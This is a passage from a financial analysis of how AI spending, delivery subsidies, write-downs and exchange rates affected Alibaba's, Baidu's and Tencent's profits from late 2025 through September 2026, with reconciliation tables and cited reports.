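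The true figure could fall outside this range. Some of the "technology businesses" may have had little to do with AI, which would lower the figure. The two RMB 2 billion assumptions are guesses informed by the accounts, and the true amounts could be higher. For example, if the traditional shopping business had an unusually good quarter, its extra profit could hide much more AI spending within Chinese e-commerce, though Jiang's account of weak demand makes that unlikely.

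The high estimate can be checked against results for the June 2026 quarter. By then Alibaba was reporting its AI laboratories and applications as a separate division, and that division's loss was RMB 10.6 billion larger than a year earlier. AI spending had grown considerably since December, so an increase that large in the December quarter would be surprising.

### From operating profit to net profit

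Adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 31.5 billion and net profit by RMB 30.8 billion. The two falls are similar because several large items between adjusted EBITA and net profit nearly cancelled out. The next table shows how each item changed net profit compared with a year earlier. It includes the June quarter of 2026, when net profit fell by a similar amount for quite different reasons.

| Change from a year earlier, in RMB billion | December quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 |
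|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITA | −31.5 | −11.5 |
| Non-cash share awards and intangible assets | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Goodwill impairment and provisions | −1.3 | −8.7 |
| Interest and investment income | +5.1 | −8.4 |
| Other income, including exchange rates | −5.0 | +0.1 |
| Income tax | +2.7 | −3.9 |
| Share of Ant Group's profit | −4.1 | 0.0 |
| Interest costs and other part-owned companies | +1.1 | 0.0 |
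| Net profit | −30.8 | −31.9 |

(Small differences are due to rounding.)

Alibaba's goodwill impairment rose from RMB 6.2 billion to RMB 9.5 billion in the December quarter, although a smaller charge for other provisions partly offset the increase. Both years' impairments related to the mixed group. Alibaba did not name the businesses, but Qwen is probably not one of them, because Alibaba developed it rather than buying it.

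#### Ant Group

Ant's contribution fell from RMB 4.5 billion to RMB 0.4 billion, partly because of AI spending and partly because some of its investments lost value. Bloomberg estimated that Ant earned about RMB 1.2 billion in the quarter.

Neither company said how much each cause contributed, but later results suggest that investment values mattered a great deal. In the September quarter of 2026, Ant's contribution rose 27% to RMB 3.5 billion, according to *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Ant was spending more on new projects and technology than a year before, but gains on its investments more than offset this. As an illustration, if AI had caused half of the earlier decline, it would have taken about another RMB 2 billion off Alibaba's net profit in the December quarter.

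### Profit in 2026

Alibaba's profit measures moved in different directions over the next three quarters. The figures below are in billions of RMB, with those for the year-earlier quarter in brackets.

| Quarter | Adjusted EBITA | Operating profit | Net profit | Adjusted net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 23.4 (54.9) | 10.6 (41.2) | 15.6 (46.4) | 16.7 (51.1) |
| March 2026 | 5.1 (32.6) | −0.8 (28.5) | 23.5 (12.0) | 0.1 (29.8) |
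| June 2026 | 27.3 (38.8) | 15.2 (35.0) | 10.4 (42.4) | 20.7 (33.5) |
| September 2026 | 32.6 (9.1) | 29.1 (5.4) | 64.5 (20.6) | 19.9 (10.4) |

Alibaba's net profit is the least reliable measure of its underlying business in this period. It nearly doubled in the March quarter, even though the company made an operating loss, and fell 75% in the June quarter, while operations were recovering.

#### March: AI overtakes deliveries

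Adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 27.5 billion in the March quarter. The mixed group's loss grew by RMB 17.7 billion, from RMB 3.4 billion to RMB 21.2 billion, while profit from Chinese e-commerce fell by RMB 15.7 billion. Smaller losses overseas, higher cloud profit and lower unallocated costs offset RMB 6.1 billion of this.

Much of the money probably went on promoting Qwen. Alibaba began a Chinese New Year campaign for the app on 6 February and named the cost of attracting Qwen users as one reason for its negative free cash flow. Marketing spending reduces profit immediately, so the campaign would explain why the loss more than doubled in three months. Alibaba also moved "technology businesses" from last to first in its explanation.

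So many reporters said AI was squeezing Alibaba's profit in the December quarter, but that claim was much closer to the truth one quarter later. The change didn't show in net profit, which rose because Alibaba's investments gained value and the year-earlier quarter had included losses on the sale of Sun Art and Intime.

#### June: a 75% fall with several causes

News reports linked the June quarter's fall in net profit to spending on AI infrastructure (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows*; Reuters, 2026, *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending*). Chan wrote that capital expenditure was weighing on profits.

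AI accounted for only part of the fall in profit, and most of its effect did not come through new infrastructure. Adjusted EBITA fell by RMB 11.5 billion, just over a third of the RMB 31.9 billion fall in net profit. Lower investment gains reduced profit by RMB 8.4 billion. Impairments and provisions reduced it by another RMB 8.7 billion, including RMB 4.5 billion of goodwill impairment and a provision for a €550 million fine from the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Alibaba also paid more tax, even though its pre-tax profit fell.

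But AI was now the main cause of the fall in adjusted EBITA. The loss on AI laboratories and applications grew from RMB 3.2 billion to RMB 13.9 billion. Alibaba attributed this to investment in AI capabilities and the higher cost of inference, the computing needed each time someone uses the Qwen app. Adjusted EBITA in the rest of the mixed group fell by a further RMB 4.0 billion, partly because of other technology businesses that Alibaba did not name. Cloud profit rose by RMB 3.2 billion.

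Profit from e-commerce barely changed, at RMB 39.7 billion compared with RMB 40.0 billion a year earlier, in the June quarter of 2025. The delivery subsidies had begun two months before that quarter ended, so its profit already included part of their cost. The steady profit therefore does not mean that deliveries had stopped losing money.

New infrastructure added to depreciation. The gap between adjusted EBITDA and adjusted EBITA rose by RMB 4.9 billion across the whole company, from RMB 6.9 billion to RMB 11.8 billion. Some of that increase was for cloud servers that earned more than they cost.

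#### September: why net profit tripled

Alibaba's net profit rose by RMB 43.9 billion in the September quarter, to about three times its level a year earlier. Eastmoney attributed the increase mainly to investment income. Adjusted net profit rose by only RMB 9.5 billion. The other RMB 34.4 billion, nearly four fifths of the increase, came from items that Alibaba excludes from the adjusted figure.

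Operations improved too, but comparison with the weak September quarter of 2025 exaggerates the improvement. In that quarter, adjusted EBITA fell 78% and operating profit fell to RMB 5.4 billion. Delivery losses were especially heavy, and Morningstar blamed the weak result on both deliveries and AI. Operating profit later reached RMB 29.1 billion, up 443%, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). Adjusted EBITA of RMB 32.6 billion was still about a fifth below the September quarter of 2024.

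Adjusted EBITA beat forecasts by 16%, but adjusted net profit was well below the RMB 26 billion that analysts expected. UBS thought a one-off tax item was probably responsible, according to 智通财经's *瑞银：阿里巴巴-W(09988)云业务增长强劲 经调整EBITA胜预期* (2026), so the shortfall is not good evidence of higher AI costs.

The recovery also supports the view that deliveries caused most of the original fall in profit, since profit rose as delivery losses shrank, even though Alibaba kept spending on AI. 信報 reported that adjusted EBITA from e-commerce rose 243%, mainly because quick commerce in China lost much less money. The shopping divisions had earned about RMB 11 billion a year earlier, so the increase was roughly RMB 26 billion. The cloud business added nearly RMB 5 billion.

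Those gains total about RMB 31 billion, but the company's adjusted EBITA rose by only RMB 23.6 billion. The rest of Alibaba, including its AI laboratories and Qwen, therefore did about RMB 7 billion worse than a year before. That figure could be a few billion too low, because the e-commerce division now includes Freshippo and parts of Cainiao, whose profits a year earlier are missing from the RMB 11 billion.

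## Why Baidu's profit fell

Higher spending on AI explains little of the fall in Baidu's profit in the December quarter. Operating profit fell mainly because revenue shrank and selling and administrative costs rose. Exchange rates then turned a RMB 1.7 billion gain into a RMB 1.1 billion loss, a swing almost as large as the fall in adjusted profit. AI's slower effects did more harm than the spending. AI probably reduced Baidu's search advertising sales, and the cloud revenue that replaced them costs more to generate.

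### Revenue and operating costs

Baidu's operating profit fell by RMB 2.4 billion. The table uses figures from Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), in billions of RMB.

| | December quarter 2024 | December quarter 2025 | Effect on operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 34.12 | 32.74 | −1.38 |
| Cost of revenue | 18.01 | 18.28 | −0.26 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 6.68 | 7.39 | −0.71 |
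| Research and development | 5.52 | 5.59 | −0.08 |
| Operating profit | 3.92 | 1.48 | −2.43 |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly on supplying its products, such as running servers or licensing films. Baidu's rose only because of its video service iQIYI, where it increased by RMB 0.38 billion. In the rest of Baidu it fell by RMB 0.14 billion, whereas it would probably have risen if Baidu's AI services were rapidly becoming more expensive to run.

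Higher selling and administrative costs accounted for about two thirds of the RMB 1.05 billion increase in costs. Baidu attributed their rise from the previous quarter mainly to expected credit losses, the money a company sets aside for bills customers may not pay. It gave no reason for the rise from a year earlier, but for the full-year increase it cited credit losses and the cost of attracting users through partners.

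Those credit losses could be connected to AI. The amount customers owed Baidu grew by 28% during 2025, to RMB 13.0 billion, while revenue fell. Businesses often pay for cloud services after they use them, so growth in cloud sales would tend to increase unpaid bills. But Baidu did not say which customers it was worried about, and they could equally have been advertisers.

Research spending rose by only RMB 0.08 billion, even though Baidu paid RMB 0.7 billion in severance that quarter, which it gave as the main reason research costs had risen since September. Share-based pay for research staff fell by RMB 0.3 billion. If all the severance went to research staff, the rest of research spending fell by about 7%.

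AI spending could still have risen within these totals. Baidu may have spent more on computing for its Ernie models and less on staff in other areas, in which case its profit would have been higher without the extra computing. But unlike Alibaba, Baidu had no division whose losses suddenly grew, and its savings elsewhere roughly covered any additional AI costs.

### Exchange rates and adjusted profit

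Baidu's adjusted profit fell by RMB 2.8 billion, or 42%, the figure in many headlines. Baidu's reconciliation of adjusted profit with net profit has no adjustment for exchange rates, so adjusted profit includes currency gains and losses. Baidu went from a currency gain of RMB 1.68 billion to a loss of RMB 1.05 billion, which lowered profit by RMB 2.73 billion before tax.

The next table breaks down the fall in adjusted profit. The investment and tax lines are calculated from Baidu's accounts, after removing the items that Baidu excludes.

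| Change from a year earlier | RMB billion |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | −2.1 |
| Exchange rates | −2.7 |
| Interest and investment income | +1.4 |
| Income tax | +0.7 |
| Share belonging to outside investors | −0.1 |
| Adjusted net profit | −2.8 |

Without the currency gain and loss, and ignoring tax on them, adjusted profit would have been about RMB 5.0 billion in both years. If Baidu had paid tax on the gain and saved tax on the loss at China's standard 25% rate, adjusted profit without them would have fallen by 14%. Either way, most of the 42% fall came from currency changes rather than AI or advertising.

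Baidu's operating business weakened, but better investment income and a lower tax bill offset much of the effect on profit. Adjusted operating profit, which excludes investment income and tax, among other items, fell by 41%, from RMB 5.0 billion to RMB 3.0 billion. It is a better measure of the business than headline profit, which fell by a similar percentage only by coincidence.

Currency losses continued in 2026. Baidu (2026) attributed a larger loss in the June quarter to changes in the exchange rate between the renminbi and the dollar. The dollar fell from RMB 6.99 at the end of December to RMB 6.79 at the end of June, so a company holding $1 billion would have lost about RMB 200 million.

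### The RMB 16.2 billion write-down

Depreciation (including the amortisation of some intangible assets) also fell in the December quarter, from RMB 1.91 billion to RMB 1.76 billion, even though Baidu had increased its capital expenditure by about half in 2025. The likely reason is the RMB 16.2 billion impairment that Baidu took in the September quarter, which was larger than its capital expenditure for the year.

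Baidu attributed the write-down to its "Core asset group". Until the December quarter, Baidu Core was the company's name for all its businesses except iQIYI. The announcement does not list the assets, but the balance sheet suggests that a large part of them were equipment or buildings. Baidu began 2025 with RMB 30.1 billion of fixed assets and spent RMB 12.1 billion on new ones. After depreciation of no more than RMB 7.9 billion, it should have had at least RMB 34 billion left, but it had RMB 26.3 billion. The difference of about RMB 8 billion is about half of the write-down. The rest was probably for other long-lived assets, such as leases.

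Baidu may have written down equipment because newer chips had made older machines uneconomic, or because the advertising business that used them was earning less as it lost advertisers. Only the first explanation would make the write-down a cost of keeping up in AI. Lin leaned towards the second, asking what the charge implied about the durability of the older businesses and whether more write-downs could follow.

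After Baidu reduced the value of these assets, it had less to depreciate, and its depreciation fell by RMB 0.46 billion between the September and December quarters. Baidu's chief financial officer, Haijian He, told investors that adjusted operating profit outside iQIYI had grown 28%, or RMB 0.61 billion, over the same period. Lower depreciation accounted for about 75% of that increase.

The write-down also makes the fall in profit from a year earlier look smaller. If depreciation had stayed at its September level, adjusted operating profit would have fallen by about 50% instead of 41%. Depreciation would then have been RMB 0.3 billion higher than in the December quarter of 2024. That increase is a rough measure of how much Baidu's recent equipment purchases would have reduced profit, and it would have been a small part of the fall.

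### New reporting categories

The causes are harder to trace because Baidu changed how it presents its results in the same quarter. It had traditionally split revenue outside iQIYI into online marketing (advertising) and everything else. In the September quarter it added a separate view of its AI businesses and promised to keep reporting the old way as well. In the December quarter it switched to three categories (AI-powered business, legacy business and others) and left out the online marketing figure. That figure was back by the June 2026 release.

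Lin called the change "partly cosmetic" but thought it made the business easier to understand. The new categories show how much revenue comes from products that Baidu regards as AI. They also split advertising between the legacy and AI-powered businesses, so an advertiser that switches from traditional to AI-based advertising adds to AI revenue without necessarily paying Baidu more.

Baidu's missing advertising figure for the December quarter can be estimated by adding legacy revenue and AI-based advertising. In quarters for which Baidu published all three figures, that sum was within about RMB 0.1 billion of online marketing revenue. For the December quarter it is RMB 15.0 billion, slightly less than the RMB 15.3 billion of the September quarter, when advertising had already fallen 18% from a year earlier, according to Deep News' *Baidu Reports Q3 Total Revenue of RMB31.17 Billion, Down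 7% YoY* (2025).

Baidu also began explaining its quarterly results by comparing them with the previous quarter instead of the same quarter a year earlier, calling this "a more meaningful perspective". Revenue rose 5% from the previous quarter but fell 4% from a year earlier. Because advertising is seasonal, the comparison with a year earlier is usually more reliable.

### AI answers and search advertising

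快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Baidu's September 2026 results, argued that the AI answers at the top of Baidu's search pages were taking space from its pay-per-click ads.

Baidu has partly acknowledged the problem. In August 2025 it described "near-term pressure" on advertising as it increased the use of AI in search. In November 2026 it gave three reasons for another fall in advertising: a difficult economy, changing competition, and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term revenue. The last reason implies that Baidu could have shown more advertisements and chose not to. Caixin said in February that AI was eroding the advertising business, and Baidu's explanation is better evidence for that view than Caixin offered, though Baidu has not said how much revenue it gave up.

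The weak economy is the least convincing of the three reasons. China's advertising industry grew 14% in 2025, by Tencent's figures, so a general shortage of advertising money cannot explain why Baidu's sales fell. Some of Baidu's customers may have suffered more than the average business, but advertisers were moving their budgets to other companies.

The Baidu app had 679 million monthly users in December 2025, about the same as a year before, so Baidu was earning less from an audience of similar size. This could be because AI answers displaced advertisements. It could also be because advertisers paid less per click as short-video apps gave them better results, or because people still opened the app but searched less often.

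Baidu's app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, down 15% from 708 million a year earlier, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Advertising revenue fell 22%, to RMB 11.9 billion. Advertising revenue per user fell by about 9%, so the loss of users accounted for more of the decline than the drop in revenue per user.

Many Baidu users may have moved to other companies' chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, the most of any AI app in China, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by 快马财媒. People can use both Baidu and Doubao, so these figures do not prove that Doubao took Baidu's users, but Doubao answers many of the questions that people used to type into a search engine.

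That possibility weakens the argument that Baidu brought the decline on itself. Without AI answers of its own, Baidu might have kept more advertisements on each page but lost even more users. In that case, AI would still have caused much of the revenue loss, but Baidu could not have avoided it by spending less on AI.

Baidu had hoped that AI-based advertising would make up the difference. Revenue from these ads grew 262% in the September quarter of 2025, to RMB 2.8 billion, and Baidu presented it as a second source of growth. It then stopped growing, and a year later it was down 15% at RMB 2.4 billion. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reported that Baidu expected competition and its own restraint to keep advertising under pressure.

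### Cloud revenue in place of advertising

AI also affects Baidu's profit by changing where its revenue comes from. Search advertising is cheap to supply once the search engine exists, while renting out AI computing requires chips, electricity and data centres for each new customer. Suppose Baidu loses RMB 10 of advertising revenue that cost RMB 3 to supply and gains RMB 10 of cloud revenue that costs RMB 7. Its revenue is the same, but it has RMB 4 less to cover its other costs.

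This is much clearer in the full-year 2025 results than in those for the December quarter. Outside iQIYI, revenue fell by RMB 2.2 billion while cost of revenue rose by RMB 6.7 billion, or 15%. Together they account for RMB 8.9 billion of the RMB 9.6 billion fall in adjusted operating profit. Baidu attributed the cost increase mainly to its AI-powered business.

The table shows the share of revenue left after these direct costs, again outside iQIYI and in billions of RMB.

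| | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2024 | 77.0 | 31.7 | 59% |
| December quarter 2024 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 52% |
| March quarter 2025 | 25.5 | 12.2 | 52% |
| June quarter 2025 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 50% |
| September quarter 2025 | 24.7 | 13.0 | 47% |
| December quarter 2025 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 50% |
| March quarter 2026 | 26.0 | 14.5 | 44% |
| June quarter 2026 | 25.2 | 14.0 | 44% |

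The share had already dropped sharply by the end of 2024, so comparing the December quarters of 2024 and 2025 misses much of the change. Lower depreciation after the write-down probably also helped the later quarter. People who blamed AI for Baidu's weaker profit were describing a real trend, but it is hard to see in that quarter's results.

Baidu's AI-powered business brought in RMB 13.0 billion more revenue in 2025 than in 2024. Even if it caused all RMB 6.7 billion of the extra direct costs, RMB 6.3 billion of the new revenue was left after paying them. Revenue from everything else outside iQIYI, mainly traditional advertising, fell by RMB 15.2 billion. On these figures, Baidu's profit fell because it lost advertising revenue, and what was left of the new AI revenue after those costs replaced less than half of the loss.

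That calculation probably makes AI's effect on profit look better than it was. The cost of supplying traditional advertising should have fallen along with its sales, which would mean that AI costs rose by more than RMB 6.7 billion. More than half of the new AI revenue came from AI-based advertising, and some of that may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought traditional advertising.

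### Results in 2026

Baidu's profit stayed below its year-earlier level through the first three quarters of 2026, apart from a misleading recovery in net profit in the September quarter. The table is in billions of RMB, with year-earlier figures in brackets.

| Quarter | Revenue | Adjusted operating profit | Net profit | Adjusted net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 32.7 (34.1) | 3.0 (5.0) | 1.8 (5.2) | 3.9 (6.7) |
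| March 2026 | 32.1 (32.5) | 3.8 (5.3) | 3.4 (7.7) | 4.3 (6.5) |
| June 2026 | 31.3 (32.7) | 3.8 (4.4) | 2.3 (7.3) | 2.6 (4.8) |
| September 2026 | 30.8 (31.2) | 1.7 (2.2) | 1.4 (−11.2) | 2.4 (3.8) |

In the first half of the year, Baidu limited the fall in operating profit by cutting other costs. In the June quarter, revenue fell by RMB 1.4 billion and Baidu's cost of revenue rose by RMB 0.7 billion, an increase it again attributed to the AI cloud. But selling and administrative costs fell by RMB 1.4 billion, partly because credit losses were lower, and research costs fell by RMB 0.5 billion, mainly because Baidu spent less on staff. As a result, operating profit was RMB 0.3 billion lower than a year before. Net profit fell by much more, RMB 5.0 billion, mostly because gains on investments were smaller.

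Baidu's underlying net profit fell by nearly half in the September quarter, although Eastmoney described the result as a return to profit. Baidu earned a net profit of RMB 1.4 billion, compared with a loss of RMB 11.2 billion a year earlier, but that loss was due to the impairment. Baidu's annual figures imply that the impairment cost it RMB 13.8 billion after tax. Without it, Baidu would have earned about RMB 2.6 billion in the September quarter of 2025.

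Cloud revenue replaced advertising revenue most clearly in the same quarter, when advertising revenue fell by RMB 3.4 billion and revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose by RMB 4.0 billion. Outside iQIYI, total revenue grew by 1%, but adjusted operating profit fell by 24%, from RMB 2.2 billion to RMB 1.7 billion. 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) reported the RMB 1.7 billion figure.

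Depreciation had become a large part of the problem. Company-wide adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, rose slightly from RMB 4.4 billion to RMB 4.5 billion. The gap between adjusted EBITDA and adjusted operating profit widened from RMB 2.2 billion to RMB 2.8 billion, which more than accounts for the RMB 0.5 billion fall in adjusted operating profit. Depreciation was already higher than before the write-down, and it will probably keep rising because Baidu's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 exceeded its total for 2025.

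## What doubling AI spending means for Tencent's profit

In the December 2025 quarter, Tencent's existing businesses grew fast enough to cover the cost of its new AI products and still raise profit. By the September 2026 quarter, new AI products cost RMB 15.2 billion and adjusted operating profit fell 6% from a year earlier. Without those products, it would have risen 8%. The change from an increase in profit in the June quarter to a fall in the September quarter came more from slower growth in the existing businesses than from the rising cost of new AI products.

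### What Tencent promised

In March 2026 Tencent pledged to more than double its spending on new AI products, from RMB 18 billion in 2025 to over RMB 36 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure covered only Hunyuan and Yuanbao, while the 2026 figure would also include "other new AI products", such as WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work.

Tencent's pledge to double spending applied to new AI products. Both figures exclude AI in existing services and chips rented to cloud customers, although the headline of Zheng's *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (2026) might suggest that all AI spending would double. The pledge was not a forecast of capital expenditure, which was RMB 79.2 billion in 2025, and Tencent gave no capital expenditure figure for 2026. The two overlap, since depreciation on a server that trains Hunyuan should count as a cost of new AI products.

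The word "double" also exaggerates the increase. Tencent spent RMB 7 billion in the December quarter, up from an average of RMB 3.7 billion in the previous three quarters. A full year at the December pace would cost RMB 28 billion, and the doubled total of RMB 36 billion was less than 30% above that.

An extra RMB 18 billion of AI spending would equal about 6% of Tencent's 2025 adjusted operating profit of RMB 280.7 billion. That profit grew by RMB 42.8 billion during the year, and the same growth again would cover the extra spending more than twice. Lau said Tencent intended to fund the new products from rising earnings in its core businesses.

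Tencent then spent at a pace well above the minimum it had promised. In the first nine months of 2026, its new AI products cost RMB 34.5 billion more than they brought in. If this net cost is the same in the December quarter as in the September quarter, it will total about RMB 50 billion for the year, 2.8 times the 2025 figure.

### Why profit rose in the December quarter

Tencent's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of supplying products) rose by RMB 17.6 billion in the December quarter. More than half of the increase, RMB 9.4 billion, came from the division that includes games, music and live streaming. Domestic games revenue grew 15% and international games revenue grew 32%. Tencent also earned a higher margin because more of its sales came from games it had developed itself. Advertising added RMB 4.4 billion, and payments and cloud computing together added the same amount.

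Tencent's AI costs were already rising. Marketing expenses increased by RMB 2.7 billion, partly to promote AI apps. Research and administrative expenses increased by RMB 4.9 billion, which Tencent attributed mainly to staff costs and to depreciation from its AI investments. The combined increase of RMB 7.6 billion was less than half of the increase in gross profit.

### What AI added to advertising and games

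Some of that extra gross profit came from AI, though it is hard to tell how much. Tencent's main evidence is that its advertising revenue grew five percentage points faster than the Chinese industry in 2025. If AI explained all of that lead, it would have added about RMB 6.6 billion of revenue, or a little under RMB 4 billion of gross profit at the division's 58% margin. That gross profit is about a fifth of what Tencent spent on new AI products that year.

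The true figure could be higher, because rival platforms also use AI in their advertising, and comparing Tencent with them leaves out any gain they all share. It could also be lower, because Tencent had other advantages. In its annual results, Tencent attributed higher ad prices to AI targeting, to advertisers using AI to make more ads, and to "closed-loop" advertising, which links to a shop or game inside WeChat so users can buy without leaving the app. Tencent also showed more ads, mainly because people searched more and spent more time on Video Accounts, WeChat's short-video service. Better AI recommendations probably kept some of them watching. But Tencent also showed slightly more ads per user, which requires no AI, and it has room to add more because it still shows fewer than its rivals.

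Advertising growth also changes for reasons unrelated to Tencent's technology. It reached 21% in the September quarter of 2025, which Morningstar's *Tencent Earnings* attributed to an upgraded advertising model and new tools for automating campaigns, then slowed to 17% in the December quarter. Mitchell told investors that e-commerce platforms had temporarily moved money from advertising to subsidies, probably including the delivery subsidies that hurt Alibaba's profit.

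By the March quarter of 2026, about 30% of advertisers' spending with Tencent went through AIM+, its tool for automating targeting, bidding and placement. This is good evidence that advertisers like the tool, but many of them would have bought advertisements anyway. A controlled test, in which some users saw advertisements chosen by the older model, would show more clearly than growth rates how much AI adds to advertising revenue.

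The causes were even more mixed by the September quarter of 2026, when advertising revenue again grew 19%. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the November earnings call, reports that Mitchell said growth would have been slower without the unexpected success of mini-dramas, short serials that people watch on their phones. The dramas are free and earn money from advertising, about 80% of it through a Tencent tool that uses AI to insert advertisements. Tencent's revenue from the dramas therefore depended on both their popularity and the AI tool.

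The evidence that AI has increased revenue is weaker for games. Lau said Tencent's games revenue had grown faster than the industry's partly because AI helped the company produce content faster, attract players and supply them with virtual teammates. But in its annual results, Tencent attributed the growth to successful games, including several from its Finnish studio Supercell.

Later figures show that players use the AI features. 张 (2026) reported in *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%* that an AI tutor in an *Honour of Kings* spin-off had reached 95% of new players, and that AI commentary from competitors' point of view had increased viewing time by 24.8%. Neither figure measures revenue. International games revenue was falling in the same quarter, so the features could not make up for a shortage of new hits. Tencent's managers said that AI could not yet handle the whole process of developing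 a game.

### Profit with and without new AI products

Tencent first reported adjusted operating profit excluding new AI products in its *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026). The calculation removes both the products' revenue and their costs, so the gap between this figure and overall adjusted operating profit is the products' operating loss. That gap is the most direct measure published by any of the three companies of how much AI reduces profit.

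Tencent also published growth rates for adjusted operating profit excluding new AI products, so we can calculate the year-earlier amounts. This profit grew 17% to RMB 84.4 billion, which implies RMB 72.1 billion in the March quarter of 2025. Actual adjusted operating profit in that quarter was RMB 69.3 billion, so the new AI products cost RMB 2.8 billion. The same method gives a cost of RMB 17.7 billion for all of 2025. That is close to the RMB 18 billion that Lau said Tencent spent on Hunyuan and Yuanbao, so the other new AI products must have cost little that year.

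The table is in billions of RMB, with growth from a year earlier in brackets. The year-earlier costs could be wrong by about RMB 0.3 billion because Tencent rounds its growth rates.

| Quarter | Adjusted operating profit | Without new AI products | Cost of new AI products | Cost a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 69.5 (+17%) | about 76.5 | 7.0 | not published |
| March 2026 | 75.6 (+9%) | 84.4 (+17%) | 8.8 | 2.8 |
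| June 2026 | 75.6 (+9%) | 86.1 (+19%) | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | 68.1 (−6%) | 83.3 (+8%) | 15.2 | 4.6 |

AI was already slowing Tencent's profit growth in the December quarter, though the headline figures didn't show it. Excluding the cost of new AI products, adjusted operating profit would have grown by 23% to 29% rather than 17%, assuming those products cost between nothing and RMB 2.8 billion a year earlier.

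Tencent planned to pay for its new AI products from growth in its core earnings, and over the nine months to September it did. In the March quarter, its existing businesses earned RMB 12.3 billion more than a year before, while new AI products cost RMB 6.0 billion more. In the June quarter, the increases were RMB 13.8 billion and RMB 7.4 billion. In the September quarter, the existing businesses earned only RMB 6.2 billion more, which did not cover the RMB 10.7 billion rise in the cost of the products. Adjusted operating profit still grew 4% over the nine months, and would have grown about 14% without new AI products.

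#### From promotion to research

Tencent's spending growth shifted from marketing to research and development during 2026. Marketing expenses grew 44% in the March quarter, when the company was promoting its AI apps and several games, but only 6% in the September quarter. Research and development expenses grew 35% in the June quarter and 42% in the September quarter. Lau told investors in November that Yuanbao had been less successful than expected and that Tencent had greatly reduced its spending on it.

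Little of the September loss came from serving users. 卫夕指北 compared Tencent's gross profit with and without new AI products and found a difference of about RMB 2 billion. Most of the remaining RMB 13 billion went to research.

This affects how long the squeeze will last, because the cost of answering users' questions rises with the number of users, whereas a company can decide how much to spend on developing its next model. On the August earnings call, Tencent's managers said building its AI business was closer to a lump-sum investment for 2026 and 2027 than a cost that would rise every year, according to AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* (2026). They expected the new products to become profitable but gave no date. By November, Tencent had apparently extended its investment in computing power to 2028, according to the headline of 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

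### Why profit fell in September 2026

Tencent's adjusted net profit fell from RMB 70.6 billion to RMB 66.5 billion in the September quarter, although revenue rose 8%. It was the first such fall in four years, according to Dolphin Research's commentary on Eastmoney. Net profit before adjustments rose 0.8%, because gains on investments and similar items increased from RMB 2.8 billion to RMB 10.1 billion.

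财新网 blamed AI investment for the lower profit, while trend's *Abkühlung im Spielegeschäft bremst Tencent* (2026) emphasised weaker games revenue, especially abroad, to explain Tencent's slower growth. The next table uses Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026) to break down the fall in adjusted operating profit.

| Change from a year earlier | RMB billion |
|---|---|
| Gross profit from games, music and other services | +4.4 |
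| Gross profit from payments and cloud | +2.3 |
| Gross profit from advertising | +2.0 |
| Gross profit from other businesses | −1.6 |
| Research and development | −9.6 |
| Marketing | −0.7 |
| Other administrative expenses | −0.2 |
| Other gains and losses, and adjustments | −1.1 |
| Adjusted operating profit | −4.5 |

Research spending rose by more than twice as much as profit fell. Tencent attributed the increase to improving its Hunyuan models and adding AI features to WeChat and its other products. It kept other administrative expenses almost unchanged.

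Analysts' forecasts also suggest that costs were the bigger surprise. Revenue was RMB 3.2 billion below the average forecast and operating profit was RMB 7.4 billion below, according to 金融界's *腾讯：Q3营收低于预期，调整后净利同比下降6%* (2026). Even if all the missing revenue had been profit, it would have explained less than half the profit shortfall. International games accounted for about half the missing revenue, so they explain more of the revenue shortfall than of the profit shortfall.

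#### Slower growth in the existing businesses

Tencent's adjusted operating profit went from growing 9% in the June quarter to falling 6% in the September quarter, a change of about 15 percentage points. Most of that change, about 11 points, came from slower growth in the existing businesses. The higher cost of new AI products accounts for the other 4 or so.

International games revenue fell 9%, from RMB 20.8 billion to RMB 18.9 billion. Exchange rates caused more than half of the decline. The earlier quarter had also been unusually strong, with several Supercell games becoming popular on social media and Tencent releasing *Dying Light: The Beast*. Domestic games revenue grew 11%, down from 17% in June.

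Advertising grew, but its gross margin fell from 57% to 52%, which Tencent blamed on the cost of running AI and of buying content for mini-dramas. At the previous year's margin, the division would have earned about RMB 1.8 billion more. Tencent did not say how much of this was due to each cause. AI's share comes on top of the RMB 15.2 billion, because advertising is one of the existing businesses, so AI costs also caused some of those businesses' slowdown.

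Depreciation of equipment and buildings rose 64%, from RMB 7.3 billion to RMB 12.0 billion. The costs in the table already include this depreciation, partly under new AI products and partly under advertising and the cloud. It will keep rising, because Tencent's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was more than twice the total for 2025.

Tencent's adjusted share of profits from companies it partly owns, which is counted after operating profit, fell by RMB 1.5 billion, mainly because some Chinese internet companies earned less. Lower tax helped offset this, and adjusted net profit fell by RMB 4.0 billion.

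### What counts as a new AI product

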